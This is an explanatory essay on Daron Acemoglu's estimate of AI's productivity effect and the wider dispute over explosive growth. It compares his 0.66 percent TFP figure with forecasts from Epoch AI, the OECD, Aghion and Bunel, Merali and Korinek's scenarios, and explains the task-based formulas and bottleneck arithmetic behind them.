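# Acemoglu's "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" and the dispute over explosive growth

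## What the dispute is about

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), by the MIT economist and 2024 Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, estimates that artificial intelligence will raise US productivity by no more than 0.66 percent in total over ten years. His first draft, from April 2024, put the figure at 0.71 percent, and people still quote both. The earlier figure appears in the abstract that the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024).

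Epoch AI, a think tank that studies trends in AI, is at the far end of the range. Its model, on standard settings, has the world economy growing by about 30 percent a year by 2035, against roughly 3 percent a year in recent history. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, present the model as a way to clarify the debate and name Acemoglu as their example of the sceptical side. Acemoglu's figure is a ten-year total and Epoch's is an annual rate, which explains some of the gap between them, but most of it would remain if both were in the same units.

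### The terms

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year, with nothing counted twice. A bakery that buys $200 of flour and sells the bread for $500 adds $300 to GDP. World output, or gross world product, is the total GDP of all countries.

Labour productivity is output per hour worked, and the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) describes it as the most common productivity measure. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital, so it captures only the growth that extra hours and extra machines don't explain. Suppose the bakery buys 12 percent more equipment, keeps its staff's hours the same and bakes 6 percent more bread. Its labour productivity has gone up 6 percent. If equipment makes up a third of its costs, the new ovens account for about 4 of those 6 points. The other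 2 are TFP, which might come from a better recipe or from software that predicts how many loaves will sell. In general, for small changes:

growth of labour productivity = growth of TFP + (capital's share of costs × growth of capital per hour)

The research organisation RAND adds a third term for improvements in the quality of the workforce.

A gain in TFP makes new equipment more worth buying, firms buy more of it, and GDP ends up rising by more than TFP did. This is why Acemoglu has two headline numbers. The 0.66 percent is TFP. The matching gain in GDP is 1.1 to 1.6 percent over the same ten years, as reported in MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*

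A task is a type of work, usually smaller than a job. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of reviewing a contract and taking a patient's history. A lawyer reviews contracts but also meets clients and argues in court, and software could take over contract review while barely affecting the rest. Economists on both sides of the dispute use task-based models, in which output comes from many tasks and either labour or capital (including software) performs each one.

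Explosive growth means growth of world output above 30 percent a year. Davidson (2021) used that threshold in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, and Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, tightened it by requiring world output in a year to exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes recoveries. If a disaster cut world output from 100 to 70 and it rose to 95 the next year, output would have grown 36 percent, but the year wouldn't count because 95 is below 130.

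### Levels and growth rates

Output that grows at an annual rate g for T years ends up (1 + g)^T times as large. Most of the confusion in this debate comes from people mixing up the annual growth rate with the total increase over the period.

A gain of 0.66 percent over ten years adds a little under 0.07 percentage points to annual growth. An economy that would have grown by 2 percent a year grows by 2.07 percent instead, and after a decade it is 22.7 percent larger rather than 21.9 percent. If output grows by 30 percent a year, it doubles about every two years and eight months and is almost 14 times as large after ten years. US GDP in 2026 is about $32 trillion, so growth at that rate would take it past $440 trillion by 2036.

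Growth of 10 percent a year is a bigger claim than it sounds. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) suggest first deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, then calculating the growth rate that requires. Becoming twice as rich takes only 4.7 percent a year, though at the average US growth rate since 1947, about 3 percent, it takes over 23 years. Becoming ten times as rich in 15 years takes 16.6 percent a year, and another 15 years at that rate would make people a hundred times as rich. Moll and Imas also point out that growth won't jump overnight, so faster growth later has to make up for a slow start. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, doubling by year 15 requires 6.1 percent in each of the remaining ten.

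Potlogea and Ho put the peak growth rates of East Asian economies in the twentieth century at around 12 percent a year, which triples output in a decade. Those were single countries catching up with richer ones, whereas the explosive growth threshold applies to the whole world.

A technology can raise the level of output once or raise the growth rate permanently. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects almost entirely the first effect. AI's contribution to annual productivity growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032. Once adoption saturates, growth stays just 0.04 points above its old trend because of shifts between sectors. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek combined the two effects in 2023. In their most optimistic projection, AI raises the level of productivity by 18 percent over ten years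 and also adds one point to a baseline growth rate of 1.5 percent. Over 20 years that gives 1.18 × 1.025^20, or about 1.93, which is the "near doubling" they describe. Without AI, productivity in their baseline rises by about a third over the same period.

### The range of forecasts

The older rows in the table below come mostly from *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, a compendium by the economist Tom Cunningham (2025), and the 2026 rows come from Moll and Imas. The two forecasts from 2023 date from the first months after ChatGPT's release and are included for historical context.

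| Date | Forecaster | Quantity | Figure | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Goldman Sachs | US labour productivity growth | +1.5 points a year | Ten years after widespread adoption |
| June 2023 | McKinsey | Productivity growth, 47 countries | +0.1 to 0.6 points a year | To 2040 |
| April 2024, later revised | Acemoglu | US TFP | +0.66% in total | Ten years |
| March 2025 | Epoch AI | World output | About 30% a year | By 2035 |
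| June 2025 | OECD | Labour productivity growth, US and UK | +0.4 to 1.3 points a year | Ten years |
| September 2025 | Penn Wharton Budget Model | US TFP and GDP | +1.5% in total | By 2035 |
| February 2026 | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | GDP growth | 10 to 15% a year | — |
| 2026 | Sholto Douglas, Anthropic researcher | Size of the economy | "Economic doublings" | The 2030s |

These rows can't be compared directly. Acemoglu's figure is for TFP, while those from Goldman Sachs, McKinsey and the OECD are for labour productivity, which also rises when workers get more equipment. Epoch AI's figure is for the whole world. In an earlier US estimate, OECD economists put the gain at 0.25 to 0.6 points a year for TFP and 0.4 to 0.9 points for labour productivity under the same scenarios. The gap between measures is bigger in the scenarios Korinek and colleagues wrote for the Anthropic Institute.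 In their mildest scenario, AI makes US GDP 1.6 percent higher by 2030, but the TFP gain behind it is only 0.7 percent, according to the comparison in MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. In their most extreme scenario, the figures are 32 percent and 13.4 percent.

Forecasts are also easy to misread because some give only the growth AI would add and others give total growth. Cunningham lists Epoch AI's 30 percent in a column for "excess" growth, though it is the total rate. This mistake hardly matters for a forecast of 30 percent, but it would matter a great deal for one of 4 percent.

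*The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, an otherwise careful guest commentary in AI Frontiers (2026), compares Acemoglu's TFP gain of 0.71 percent over ten years with an 18 percent annual growth rate from one of Korinek's earlier scenarios and finds a "25-fold difference". That divides an annual rate by a ten-year total. With both figures on an annual basis, the ratio is about 250. Because the 18 percent refers to GDP, it should be compared with Acemoglu's GDP range instead of his TFP figure, which lowers the ratio to roughly 110 to 165.

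The forecasts still differ widely when they are all expressed as extra GDP after ten years, assuming that hours worked don't change. Acemoglu's estimate is 1.1 to 1.6 percent. Conversable Economist's *AI and future growth* (2026) calculates that the top of the OECD's range gives about 13 percent, or some $4 trillion of additional output. Goldman Sachs's estimate is around 15 percent. Ten years at Amodei's rates would leave the economy two to three times as large as it would be with 2 percent growth, and ten years at 30 percent would leave it about eleven times as large. Converting Acemoglu's figure from TFP to GDP roughly doubles it, but this closes very little of the gap.

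Not all of the figures in the top rows are forecasts in the ordinary sense. Epoch AI's 30 percent is a model's output with its default inputs. Potlogea and Ho say they built the model for qualitative insight, and they consider its default result of 23 percent growth for 2027 extremely unlikely. Cunningham quotes Ege Erdil, the model's lead author, as saying that he doesn't expect 30 percent average growth in the US over the next ten years.

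The company figures are even less precise. Moll and Imas read Douglas's advice to price in "economic doublings", which Elon Musk endorsed, as growth of 100 percent a year. The words they quote would also fit two doublings over the decade, which would require only about 15 percent a year. Amodei says only that AI could produce growth of 10 to 15 percent. In the scenarios from his company's institute, growth reaches that range only in the extreme case, at 15 percent a year by 2030, and Korinek and colleagues do not estimate how likely that case is. In October 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark cited a projection that US output would approach $44 trillion by 2030, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Warns AI Could Transform US Economy by 2030*. From $32 trillion in 2026, that is growth of a little over 8 percent a year, if both figures are in the same dollars.

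### How people use the estimate in arguments about timelines

In debates about AI, a timeline is a forecast of when AI will be able to do most of the work that people do. Short timelines put that a few years away. People regularly cite Acemoglu's figure as a reason to doubt short timelines, or at least to doubt the upheaval that is supposed to follow. In an August Mastodon post, Cottica (2026) praised the paper as support for the view that "AI is just another technology". He put the predicted gain at about 0.064 percent a year and summed it up as "not zero, but no singularity". A singularity is the point at which technological progress escapes human control. The economics columnist Tim Harford (2025) made a milder point with the figure in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* He compared it, rounded to 0.1 points a year, with growth above 20 percent from Epoch AI and 7 percent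 from the investment firm ARK Invest, and remarked that such a small gain might go unnoticed.

Cottica's argument confuses the question of when AI will be able to do a given kind of work with the question of how much output will rise once it can. The answer to one doesn't determine the answer to the other. If a law firm spends 5 percent of its budget on reviewing contracts, software that does the reviewing for free saves it at most 5 percent, whether the software arrives in 2027 or 2047.

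Acemoglu worked on the second question. For the first, he used estimates from earlier studies that AI can do or speed up about a fifth of tasks, and that automating 23 percent of those will be profitable within ten years. His calculation therefore assumes a pace of AI progress. Someone who expects powerful AI soon rejects that assumption, so citing his 0.66 percent estimate to them only repeats it. The estimate is a stronger argument against someone who goes from "AI can do this" to "output will soar" without asking what share of the economy "this" makes up or whether using AI for it is profitable.

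Many economists now expect AI's capabilities to improve rapidly but the economy to respond slowly. Charles Jones of Stanford, in an article discussed in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), accepts that AI's abilities have grown very rapidly and will continue to, yet expects only a modest effect on total growth in the medium term. Moll and Imas think an explosion in capabilities is already happening, but their baseline for growth over the next 10 to 15 years is 4 to 5 percent a year, far above Acemoglu's and far below explosive. The economists surveyed in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* expect AI in 2030 to be well beyond today's systems, with GDP and TFP close to their historical trends. They give exceptionally rapid progress a 14 percent chance, and in that case they think growth could rise a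 lot.

The argument for explosive growth is similarly conditional. Erdil and Besiroglu consider AI that can replace human labour across most or all tasks, and they give about even odds that such automation will arrive, and explosive growth will follow, by the end of this century. This is compatible with Acemoglu's estimate, because AI could raise TFP by 0.66 percent by 2034 and world output could still grow by 30 percent a year in the 2060s. The two views conflict only for someone who expects AI to replace labour across most of the economy within Acemoglu's ten years.

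## How Acemoglu arrives at 0.66 percent, and what other inputs give

Acemoglu's estimate is the product of four numbers. He can multiply them because of Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. For small changes in a competitive economy, the TFP gain is the sum of each activity's productivity gain multiplied by its share of GDP. If bookkeeping makes up 2 percent of GDP and bookkeepers become 10 percent more productive, TFP rises by 0.2 percent.

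### Why the theorem holds only for small changes

In a competitive economy prices reflect costs, so an activity's share of GDP shows how much a little more of it is worth. Firms have also already chosen the cheapest mix of tasks they know, so when one task gets slightly cheaper, adjusting the mix saves almost nothing extra, and the theorem holds without counting that saving. But when a task gets much cheaper, adjusting the mix can save more than the lower cost does by itself.

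Suppose an engineering firm spends 10 percent of its budget on technical drawings. If drawings become 1 percent cheaper, its total costs fall by 0.1 percent, however it responds. If they become 90 percent cheaper, weighting by the old share gives a fall of 9 percent. That is correct for a firm that needs a fixed number of drawings per project, but a firm that can use extra drawings in place of physical prototypes saves more. The extra saving depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At an elasticity of 2, which is high, the firm's costs fall by 47 percent.

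### The four inputs

Acemoglu multiplies the share of tasks exposed to AI, the share of those that are profitable to automate, the labour cost saving in each, and labour's share of costs:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

The 20 percent comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou and colleagues, 2023). Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each occupational task takes without loss of quality. Acemoglu weights the exposed tasks by pay.

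The 23 percent comes from *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg et al., 2024). The paper studied only computer vision, software that interprets images, and compared the cost of building and running it with the wages it would save. At the costs of the time, automation would have saved money on tasks that account for 23 percent of the wages firms spend on vision tasks. Acemoglu applies this share to all exposed tasks, most of which involve text, and treats it as the share that will be profitable to automate within ten years. Multiplying the two shares gives tasks worth 4.6 percent of GDP.

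The 27 percent saving is an average of two results. Noy and Zhang gave ChatGPT to a random half of about 450 professionals doing writing tasks such as press releases and short reports, and those with ChatGPT took 40 percent less time. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed some 5,000 customer support agents while their company rolled out an AI assistant that suggested replies, and agents with it resolved 14 percent more issues per hour. The two measures differ slightly, since 14 percent more issues per hour means about 12 percent less time per issue, but the difference hardly matters at this size.

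Labour makes up 53.5 percent of the cost of the affected tasks, so if AI cuts their labour costs by 27 percent, their total cost falls by 14.4 percent. These tasks account for 4.6 percent of GDP, which makes the overall gain 0.66 percent. The changes are small, so the theorem's main limitation has little effect on the result. An elasticity of 2 would raise the gain only to about 0.9 percent.

Acemoglu's variants give similar results. Adding a third experiment, in which programmers with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot finished a task 56 percent faster, raises the average saving to 37 percent and the TFP gain to about 0.9 percent. Assuming cheaper computing, which makes more tasks profitable to automate, also gives about 0.9 percent. That result implies a profitable share of roughly 31 percent instead of 23.

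### Easy and hard tasks

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66 percent may be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. An easy task has an outcome that someone can observe and check, and that depends in a simple way on what the worker does. His examples include boiling an egg and confirming the identity of someone locked out of an account. In a hard task, such as diagnosing and treating a persistent cough, the right action depends on many details of the situation, and there is no objective measure of success for an AI to learn from. An AI that learns from records of doctors' decisions may end up about as good as an average doctor.

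Acemoglu assumes that AI saves only about 7 percent of labour costs in hard tasks, a quarter of the saving in easy ones. This lowers the TFP gain from 0.66 to 0.53 percent, which implies that a little over a quarter of the affected tasks are hard. The 7 percent is a judgement rather than a measurement, but the correction is too small to change his conclusion.

Acemoglu's two TFP figures, 0.53 and 0.66 percent, lead to his estimate that GDP will rise by 0.93 to 1.16 percent over ten years. If the capital stock grows in step with output, the GDP gain is the TFP gain divided by labour's share, and dividing the two figures by 0.57 reproduces his range. A larger investment boom could raise GDP by at most 1.56 percent.

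### What the calculation leaves out

Acemoglu lists several ways AI can raise productivity but counts only two: taking over tasks from people, and making people faster at the tasks they keep. He leaves out improvements in tasks machines already do, useful new tasks, and faster science.

He leaves out the improvements because, he argues, generative AI affects quite different tasks from those that robots, manufacturing equipment and earlier software took over. This is reasonable for chatbots, but less so for AI in general, since firms also use it in robots and fraud detection. The omission could be large. According to the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti, firms switch a task from people to machines when the two cost the same, so productivity rises only afterwards, as the machines keep improving. In the sectors they examined, machines improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster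 than people. Capital accounts for somewhat under half of all costs, so if AI sped up the improvement of existing machines by 0.1 percentage points a year, TFP would be over 0.4 percent higher after a decade, which is about two-thirds of Acemoglu's whole estimate.

Acemoglu worries that many new tasks will be manipulative, such as targeted advertising and producing misinformation. Using studies of social media, he calculates that such tasks could add 2 percent to GDP while lowering welfare by 0.72 percent. His 0.66 percent estimate includes neither number. But even if some new tasks do harm, it doesn't follow that the useful ones will add nothing, and Acemoglu himself considers new tasks very important. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), he says that tasks created since the Second World War make up 40 to 50 percent of the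 work Americans do today, and he hopes AI will bring both automation and new tasks. New tasks may take longer than ten years to matter, though his paper doesn't establish that.

Acemoglu excludes AI-driven scientific advances from his estimate in a single sentence, because he considers large ones unlikely within ten years. Models of explosive growth get much of their acceleration from such advances.

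By leaving out science, Acemoglu also makes a forecast about AI's capabilities, and his inputs contain other such forecasts. The exposure ratings describe language models of early 2023, and the cost savings come from the first generation of tools built on such models. He holds both fixed for a decade, so his result is not independent evidence about how quickly AI will improve.

The first two inputs matter most. Even if AI did the affected tasks for free, making the labour saving 100 percent, the formula would give only 2.5 percent, because those tasks make up just 4.6 percent of GDP. A much larger gain would require AI to become useful and profitable in a larger part of the economy.

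### The same formula with other inputs

In *AI and Growth* (2024), Aghion and Bunel used Acemoglu's formula with their own reading of the evidence and got ten times his result. The MIT Stone Center, whose online calculator lets readers try their own values, lists their inputs as 60 percent of tasks exposed, half of those profitable to automate, a 40 percent cost saving and a labour share of 57 percent. Multiplied together, these give a productivity gain of 6.8 percent over ten years, or about 0.68 points a year.

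Exposure accounts for the largest part of the difference between Aghion and Bunel's estimate and Acemoglu's. Using their 60 percent in Acemoglu's calculation and changing nothing else raises his result from 0.66 percent to 2.0 percent. Changing only the profitability figure to theirs gives 1.4 percent, and changing only the saving gives just under 1 percent. Aghion and Bunel also made an estimate without the formula, based on the productivity gains of past technological revolutions. It was higher than their estimate from the formula, at 0.8 to 1.3 points a year.

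Goldman Sachs disagrees with Acemoglu mainly on how many tasks AI will take over. MIT Sloan contrasts the bank's forecast of a 7 percent rise in global GDP with his roughly 1 percent for the United States. In June 2024, Goldman published an interview with Acemoglu in *Gen AI: too much spend, too little benefit?*, along with a reply from its economist Joseph Briggs, who expected AI to automate 25 percent of all work tasks and raise US productivity by 9 percent over the decade. Briggs accepted that automating many exposed tasks wasn't yet cost-effective, but argued that costs would fall, as they usually do for new technologies. He also counted output from new tasks and from workers who move to other jobs. His point about costs is a good one, since Acemoglu's 23 percent reflects what vision systems cost when Svanberg and colleagues did their study, but his 25 percent is as much an assumption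 as Acemoglu's 4.6 percent.

The OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief also start from task-level gains and exposure. In *Miracle or Myth?* they replace the profitability figure with likely adoption rates and use a model of many industries that buy from one another, which gives 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth a year. The range rises to 0.3 to 0.9 points in the abstract of a later version, which the Japanese economics blogger himaginary (2025) reprints in *奇跡か伝説か?*. Over ten years, even 0.3 points a year adds up to more than four times Acemoglu's figure.

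### Merali's estimate of 20 percent

The highest number from the formula comes from Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025). More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks that took 26 minutes on average, either alone or with one of 13 language models. They received fixed base pay per task plus a quality bonus, so their base earnings per minute measured speed. Those earnings were 81 percent higher with AI. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by another 8 percent. Extrapolating that trend to the middle of the coming decade implies that workers would produce 175 percent more per hour with AI than without it.

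| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Merali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of tasks | 20% | 60% | 19.9% |
| Share of those profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | No such input |
| Gain per task | 27% | 40% | 175% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 57% |
| Result over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 19.9% |

Dropping the profitability input raises the estimate almost as much as using 175 percent does, though the 175 percent gets most of the attention. Merali leaves out profitability because running a language model costs very little compared with a professional's wages. That is true, but firms also have to pay to connect the model to their systems, check its output and reorganise work around it. Restoring Acemoglu's 23 percent reduces the estimate from 20 percent to 4.6 percent.

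The 175 percent is also an increase in output per hour, while the 27 percent it replaces is a cost saving. Acemoglu's formula requires a cost saving, which can't exceed 100 percent. Someone who produces 2.75 times as much per hour needs 64 percent less time per task, and with a 64 percent saving the formula gives 7.2 percent instead of 20. Restoring the 23 percent as well lowers the result to 1.7 percent.

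A small-change formula is not accurate for a gain this large. If firms need tasks in fixed proportions, Merali's inputs give a TFP gain of 7.8 percent. An elasticity of substitution of 1 gives about 12 percent, and an elasticity of 2 gives 19.9 percent, exactly the published figure. The estimate of 20 percent therefore depends on an unstated assumption that firms can easily replace other work with the tasks AI has made cheap.

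Merali uses the gain at the midpoint of the ten years, which makes the 7.2 percent estimate too low, because a ten-year total should use the gain at the end. On the same trend, the time saved would reach 76 percent by year ten, which raises the estimate to 8.6 percent.

### How the 2023 inputs have aged

Acemoglu's figure for the saving per task now looks too low. The 81 percent gain in output per hour means 45 percent less time per task, which is about 1.7 times Acemoglu's 27 percent saving, not triple as Merali describes it. Putting 45 percent into Acemoglu's calculation gives 1.1 percent instead of 0.66 percent.

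These were still short, self-contained tasks of the kind Acemoglu calls easy, and the gains were not statistically distinguishable from zero on work that required several steps with outside tools. The result for multi-step work is a poor guide to AI agents, which carry out such steps on their own, because participants had only a chat window with limited tool access. The experiment also suggests that people lower the quality of the best models' work. On analytical tasks, the strongest models working alone earned average grades above 6 out of 7, while people working with AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had. Firms that give AI a whole task might therefore save more than the experiment shows.

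Anthropic has reported larger savings. In a November 2025 study, its model Claude estimated from transcripts of real conversations that AI cut the time for a typical task by about 80 percent. From this, Anthropic calculated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth. The transcripts leave out the time people spent checking and correcting the answers outside the conversation. If the 23 percent stays in the calculation, even free AI would yield only 2.5 percent over ten years. The gain per task therefore can't explain the entire gap between Anthropic's estimate and Acemoglu's, although *AI Economics* (2026), a blog comparison of the two, attributes all of it to that gain.

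The exposure figure has held up less well. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 15 percent of tasks were exposed to a language model alone, and 47 to 56 percent to a model with software built on top of it. Much of that software was hypothetical in early 2023 but on sale by 2026. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, name coding assistants and search tools among the products. An exposure of around 50 percent is now easier to defend than 20 percent.

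Nobody has a good replacement for the 23 percent figure for profitability. It describes custom-built vision systems, whereas a firm can subscribe to a language model for a small fraction of a professional's pay. But Carollo and colleagues report that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, which is odd if using it would be profitable for half of the exposed tasks. Slow adoption could explain this, as could integration costs that aren't included in the subscription price.

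With 50 percent exposure, a 45 percent saving and Acemoglu's other two inputs, the formula gives 2.8 percent over ten years. Assuming that half the exposed tasks are profitable to automate raises this to 6 percent. Newer evidence supports an estimate four to nine times Acemoglu's. This is close to the OECD's range and still under 0.7 points a year.

### Acemoglu's defence in 2026

Acemoglu has barely changed his estimate. In *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported for Fortune that in June 2026 Acemoglu put the TFP gain over the next decade at roughly 0.55 percent, close to his figure with hard tasks included. He still expected AI to take over only about 5 percent of tasks profitably and to raise GDP by 1 to 1.5 percent. He argued that automation is profitable only when the machine is much cheaper or better than the person, because the cost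 of fitting it into a firm can cancel out a small advantage.

O'Donnell (2026) asked Acemoglu whether agents had changed his mind, in *Nobel prize-winning economist remains skeptical of AI claims*, a reprint of the MIT Technology Review interview *Three things in AI to watch, according to a Nobel-winning economist*. Acemoglu called selling agents as replacements for workers "a losing proposition" because jobs combine many different tasks. An X-ray technician, he said, handles 30 tasks, from taking patient histories to organising archives of images, and moves between them without effort. An agent would need a separate tool or procedure for many of them. He also sees a shortage of AI applications as easy to use as Word or PowerPoint were.

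The objection is stronger against forecasts of mass unemployment than against a higher productivity estimate. In a task-based model, AI doesn't need to do the technician's whole job. If it does ten of the 30 tasks well, Acemoglu's formula counts those ten. The formula has no input for switching between tasks, so switching matters only if it makes automating the separate tasks unprofitable. The point about applications directly affects the 23 percent, but it could stop being true within a few years. Acemoglu told O'Donnell that "there's a huge amount of uncertainty", which a ceiling of 0.66 percent doesn't show.

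In October 2026 Acemoglu debated the quality of the technology itself with the economist Joshua Gans, who collected their posts in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026). Acemoglu granted that current models have impressive capabilities but suspected that AI companies were building "distorted intelligence rather than superintelligence", brittle systems that malfunction more as people demand more of them. He wanted to confine AI to safe domains. Gans answered that a system can be both superintelligent and distorted, and that confining AI would stop the experiments through which people discover uses for it. If Acemoglu is right about brittleness, savings in hard tasks will stay low. His restrictions would also keep the share of automated tasks low, but because of policy rather than what AI can do.

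Acemoglu doesn't rule out large gains, but he told Lichtenberg that for huge productivity gains from automation "we really, really need something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can). He doubts that AGI is near, because current models can't sense the mood of a group or connect distant ideas, and they fail where human judgement matters most. Erdil and Besiroglu's case for explosive growth also depends on AI of roughly this kind.

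## Models in which AI replaces labour widely, and the bottleneck reply

Acemoglu expects AI to take over about 5 percent of tasks profitably within ten years. In models of explosive growth, AI can do most of the work people do today, which changes what limits the economy.

Normally, firms can build more machines but not more people. Each extra machine has fewer workers to run it, so it adds less to output than the one before. If capital earns 35 percent of income, doubling the number of machines with the same workforce raises output by only about 27 percent. But if investment can double the workforce as well, output doubles, and the next round of investment is as productive as the last.

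*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's technical paper on its growth model, builds this into a loop:

1. The world invests in chips, and in research on better chips and algorithms.
2. The extra computing power trains AI that can do a larger share of tasks, and runs more copies of it as "digital workers".
3. Digital workers add to human labour in the tasks they can do, and output rises.
4. Part of the extra output pays for more computing power.

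The human workforce in the model starts at 3.6 billion and grows by 0.25 percent a year. The growth rate of the digital workforce depends mostly on what each digital worker costs. Suppose a digital worker costs $40,000 to build and adds $40,000 of output a year, and its owner reinvests half of that. Ignoring wear and tear, the digital workforce then grows by 50 percent a year. If each digital worker costs $400,000 instead, the growth rate is 5 percent. Once AI can do every task, human labour stops limiting output.

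GATE holds TFP constant. When AI takes over a task, Acemoglu counts the saving as a TFP gain, whereas GATE counts the AI as additional labour. Epoch AI's 30 percent output growth therefore doesn't imply TFP growth anywhere near 30 percent.

### Epoch AI's results and their weak points

On the default settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year requires automating 50 to 70 percent of tasks. Potlogea and Ho were surprised that growth accelerated so early, so they tried three changes that might slow it. They assumed that AI developers see only a tenth of the benefit of their research, that investors think there is an even chance automation will stop at 30 percent of tasks, and that workers who lose a task to AI never move to another. With all three changes, growth is 12 percent a year at 40 percent automation. It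 still becomes explosive around when AI can do every task, even if it isn't yet doing them all.

The implausible default forecast of 23 percent growth for 2027 and the investment figures are both signs that something is wrong. In the default simulation, the world invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or about 24 percent of world output. The technical paper puts worldwide saving at around 27 percent of output, so AI would absorb nearly all of it. OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project is a fiftieth the size of the simulated investment.

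GATE produces such large numbers because a single planner makes all the decisions and, by default, knows exactly how AI will develop. Workers worldwide earn roughly $50 trillion a year, so bringing full automation forward is worth an enormous upfront cost. Adding the research and investor frictions lowers AI investment to about 15 percent of world output, still far above the actual level.

Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the gap. They suggest that investors may fear regulation or taxes, or doubt that robots will be cheap, and they take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. It could equally be evidence that returns are lower than GATE assumes. Lower returns would also affect the growth results, because the number of digital workers at any level of automation depends on past investment. Even the 12 percent figure probably relies on far more spending than anyone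 has planned.

They argue that some of GATE's omissions raise its growth forecasts and others lower them. The model leaves out slow adoption, robotics and market power, but also TFP growth and the possibility that AI rapidly improves its own software without more chips. They also worry that adding bottlenecks until growth looks normal would build the answer into the model. They conclude that it is overconfident to put the chance of explosive growth this century below 1 percent or above 99 percent.

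### How much bottlenecks limit output

Economists usually object that the tasks AI can't do will hold back everything else. GATE already includes this effect. Its substitution parameter, ρ, is −0.65, which gives an elasticity of substitution of 1/(1 − ρ), or about 0.61. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo assumed an elasticity of 0.5 in a 2022 paper, and Korinek and colleagues use the same value.

When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output is the harmonic mean of the amounts of each task, so 1/output is the average of 1/amount. If there is one unit of every task and AI then makes a share s of tasks free and unlimited, those tasks contribute zero to the average. 1/output falls to 1 − s, so output rises from 1 to at most 1/(1 − s).

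That assumes everyone stays in the same task. If people leave the free tasks and spread over the rest, each remaining task gets 1/(1 − s) times as much labour, and the limit becomes 1/(1 − s)². Suppose half the work of building houses is design and half is construction. Free designs can at most double the number of houses if the designers stay in design, or quadruple it if they all become as good at building as the existing builders.

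For other elasticities σ, the exponent is σ/(1 − σ) when labour does not move and 1/(1 − σ) when it does. The table shows maximum output as a multiple of its starting level.

| Share of tasks that become free | Elasticity 0.5, labour stays | Elasticity 0.5, labour moves | GATE's elasticity, labour moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (Acemoglu's share) | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.13 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
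| 50% | 2 | 4 | 5.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 345 |

Acemoglu's formula gives only 2.5 percent for free AI, less than the 5 to 13 percent in the first row, because it treats only the labour in a task as free and doesn't count the benefit of using more of it. The elasticity matters a good deal at high levels of automation, but the share of tasks automated matters far more. Changing the elasticity from 0.5 to GATE's value raises the first-row limit from 10 to 13 percent, while automating half of tasks instead of 4.6 percent raises the limit from 10 to 300 percent. Most of the disagreement between Acemoglu and Epoch AI is therefore about how much AI will automate and how quickly AI labour will accumulate.

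The choice of elasticity is still open to question. GATE's value comes from economy-wide estimates. According to Korinek and colleagues, Jones and Tonetti use evidence on how easily capital replaces labour only to set a bound on the elasticity between tasks, and assume a value below 0.5. A lower elasticity makes bottlenecks tighter.

The limits in the table apply to the level of output, so growth eventually runs out for any fixed share of automated tasks, and explosive growth lasts only if that share keeps rising. If 30 percent of tasks are free, output can reach 2.5 times its starting level with GATE's elasticity, which takes five years at 20 percent growth. Raising the share from 30 to 50 percent allows a little over three more years of growth at 30 percent.

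*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by complexity and assumes that AI can do increasingly complex ones over time. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, AI eventually does all of them and wages collapse. If there are always enough tasks too complex for AI, people never run out of work and wages can keep rising.

### Three scenarios for 2030

The scenarios Korinek and colleagues published in September 2026 cover only the United States, and only up to the start of 2030. In these scenarios, AI affects cognitive work, such as management, sales and office jobs, and robotics does not advance.

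| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of the work in those tasks that uses AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people or firms use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **TFP in 2030, compared with no AI** | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
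| **GDP in 2030, compared with no AI** | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| **GDP growth in the final year** | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

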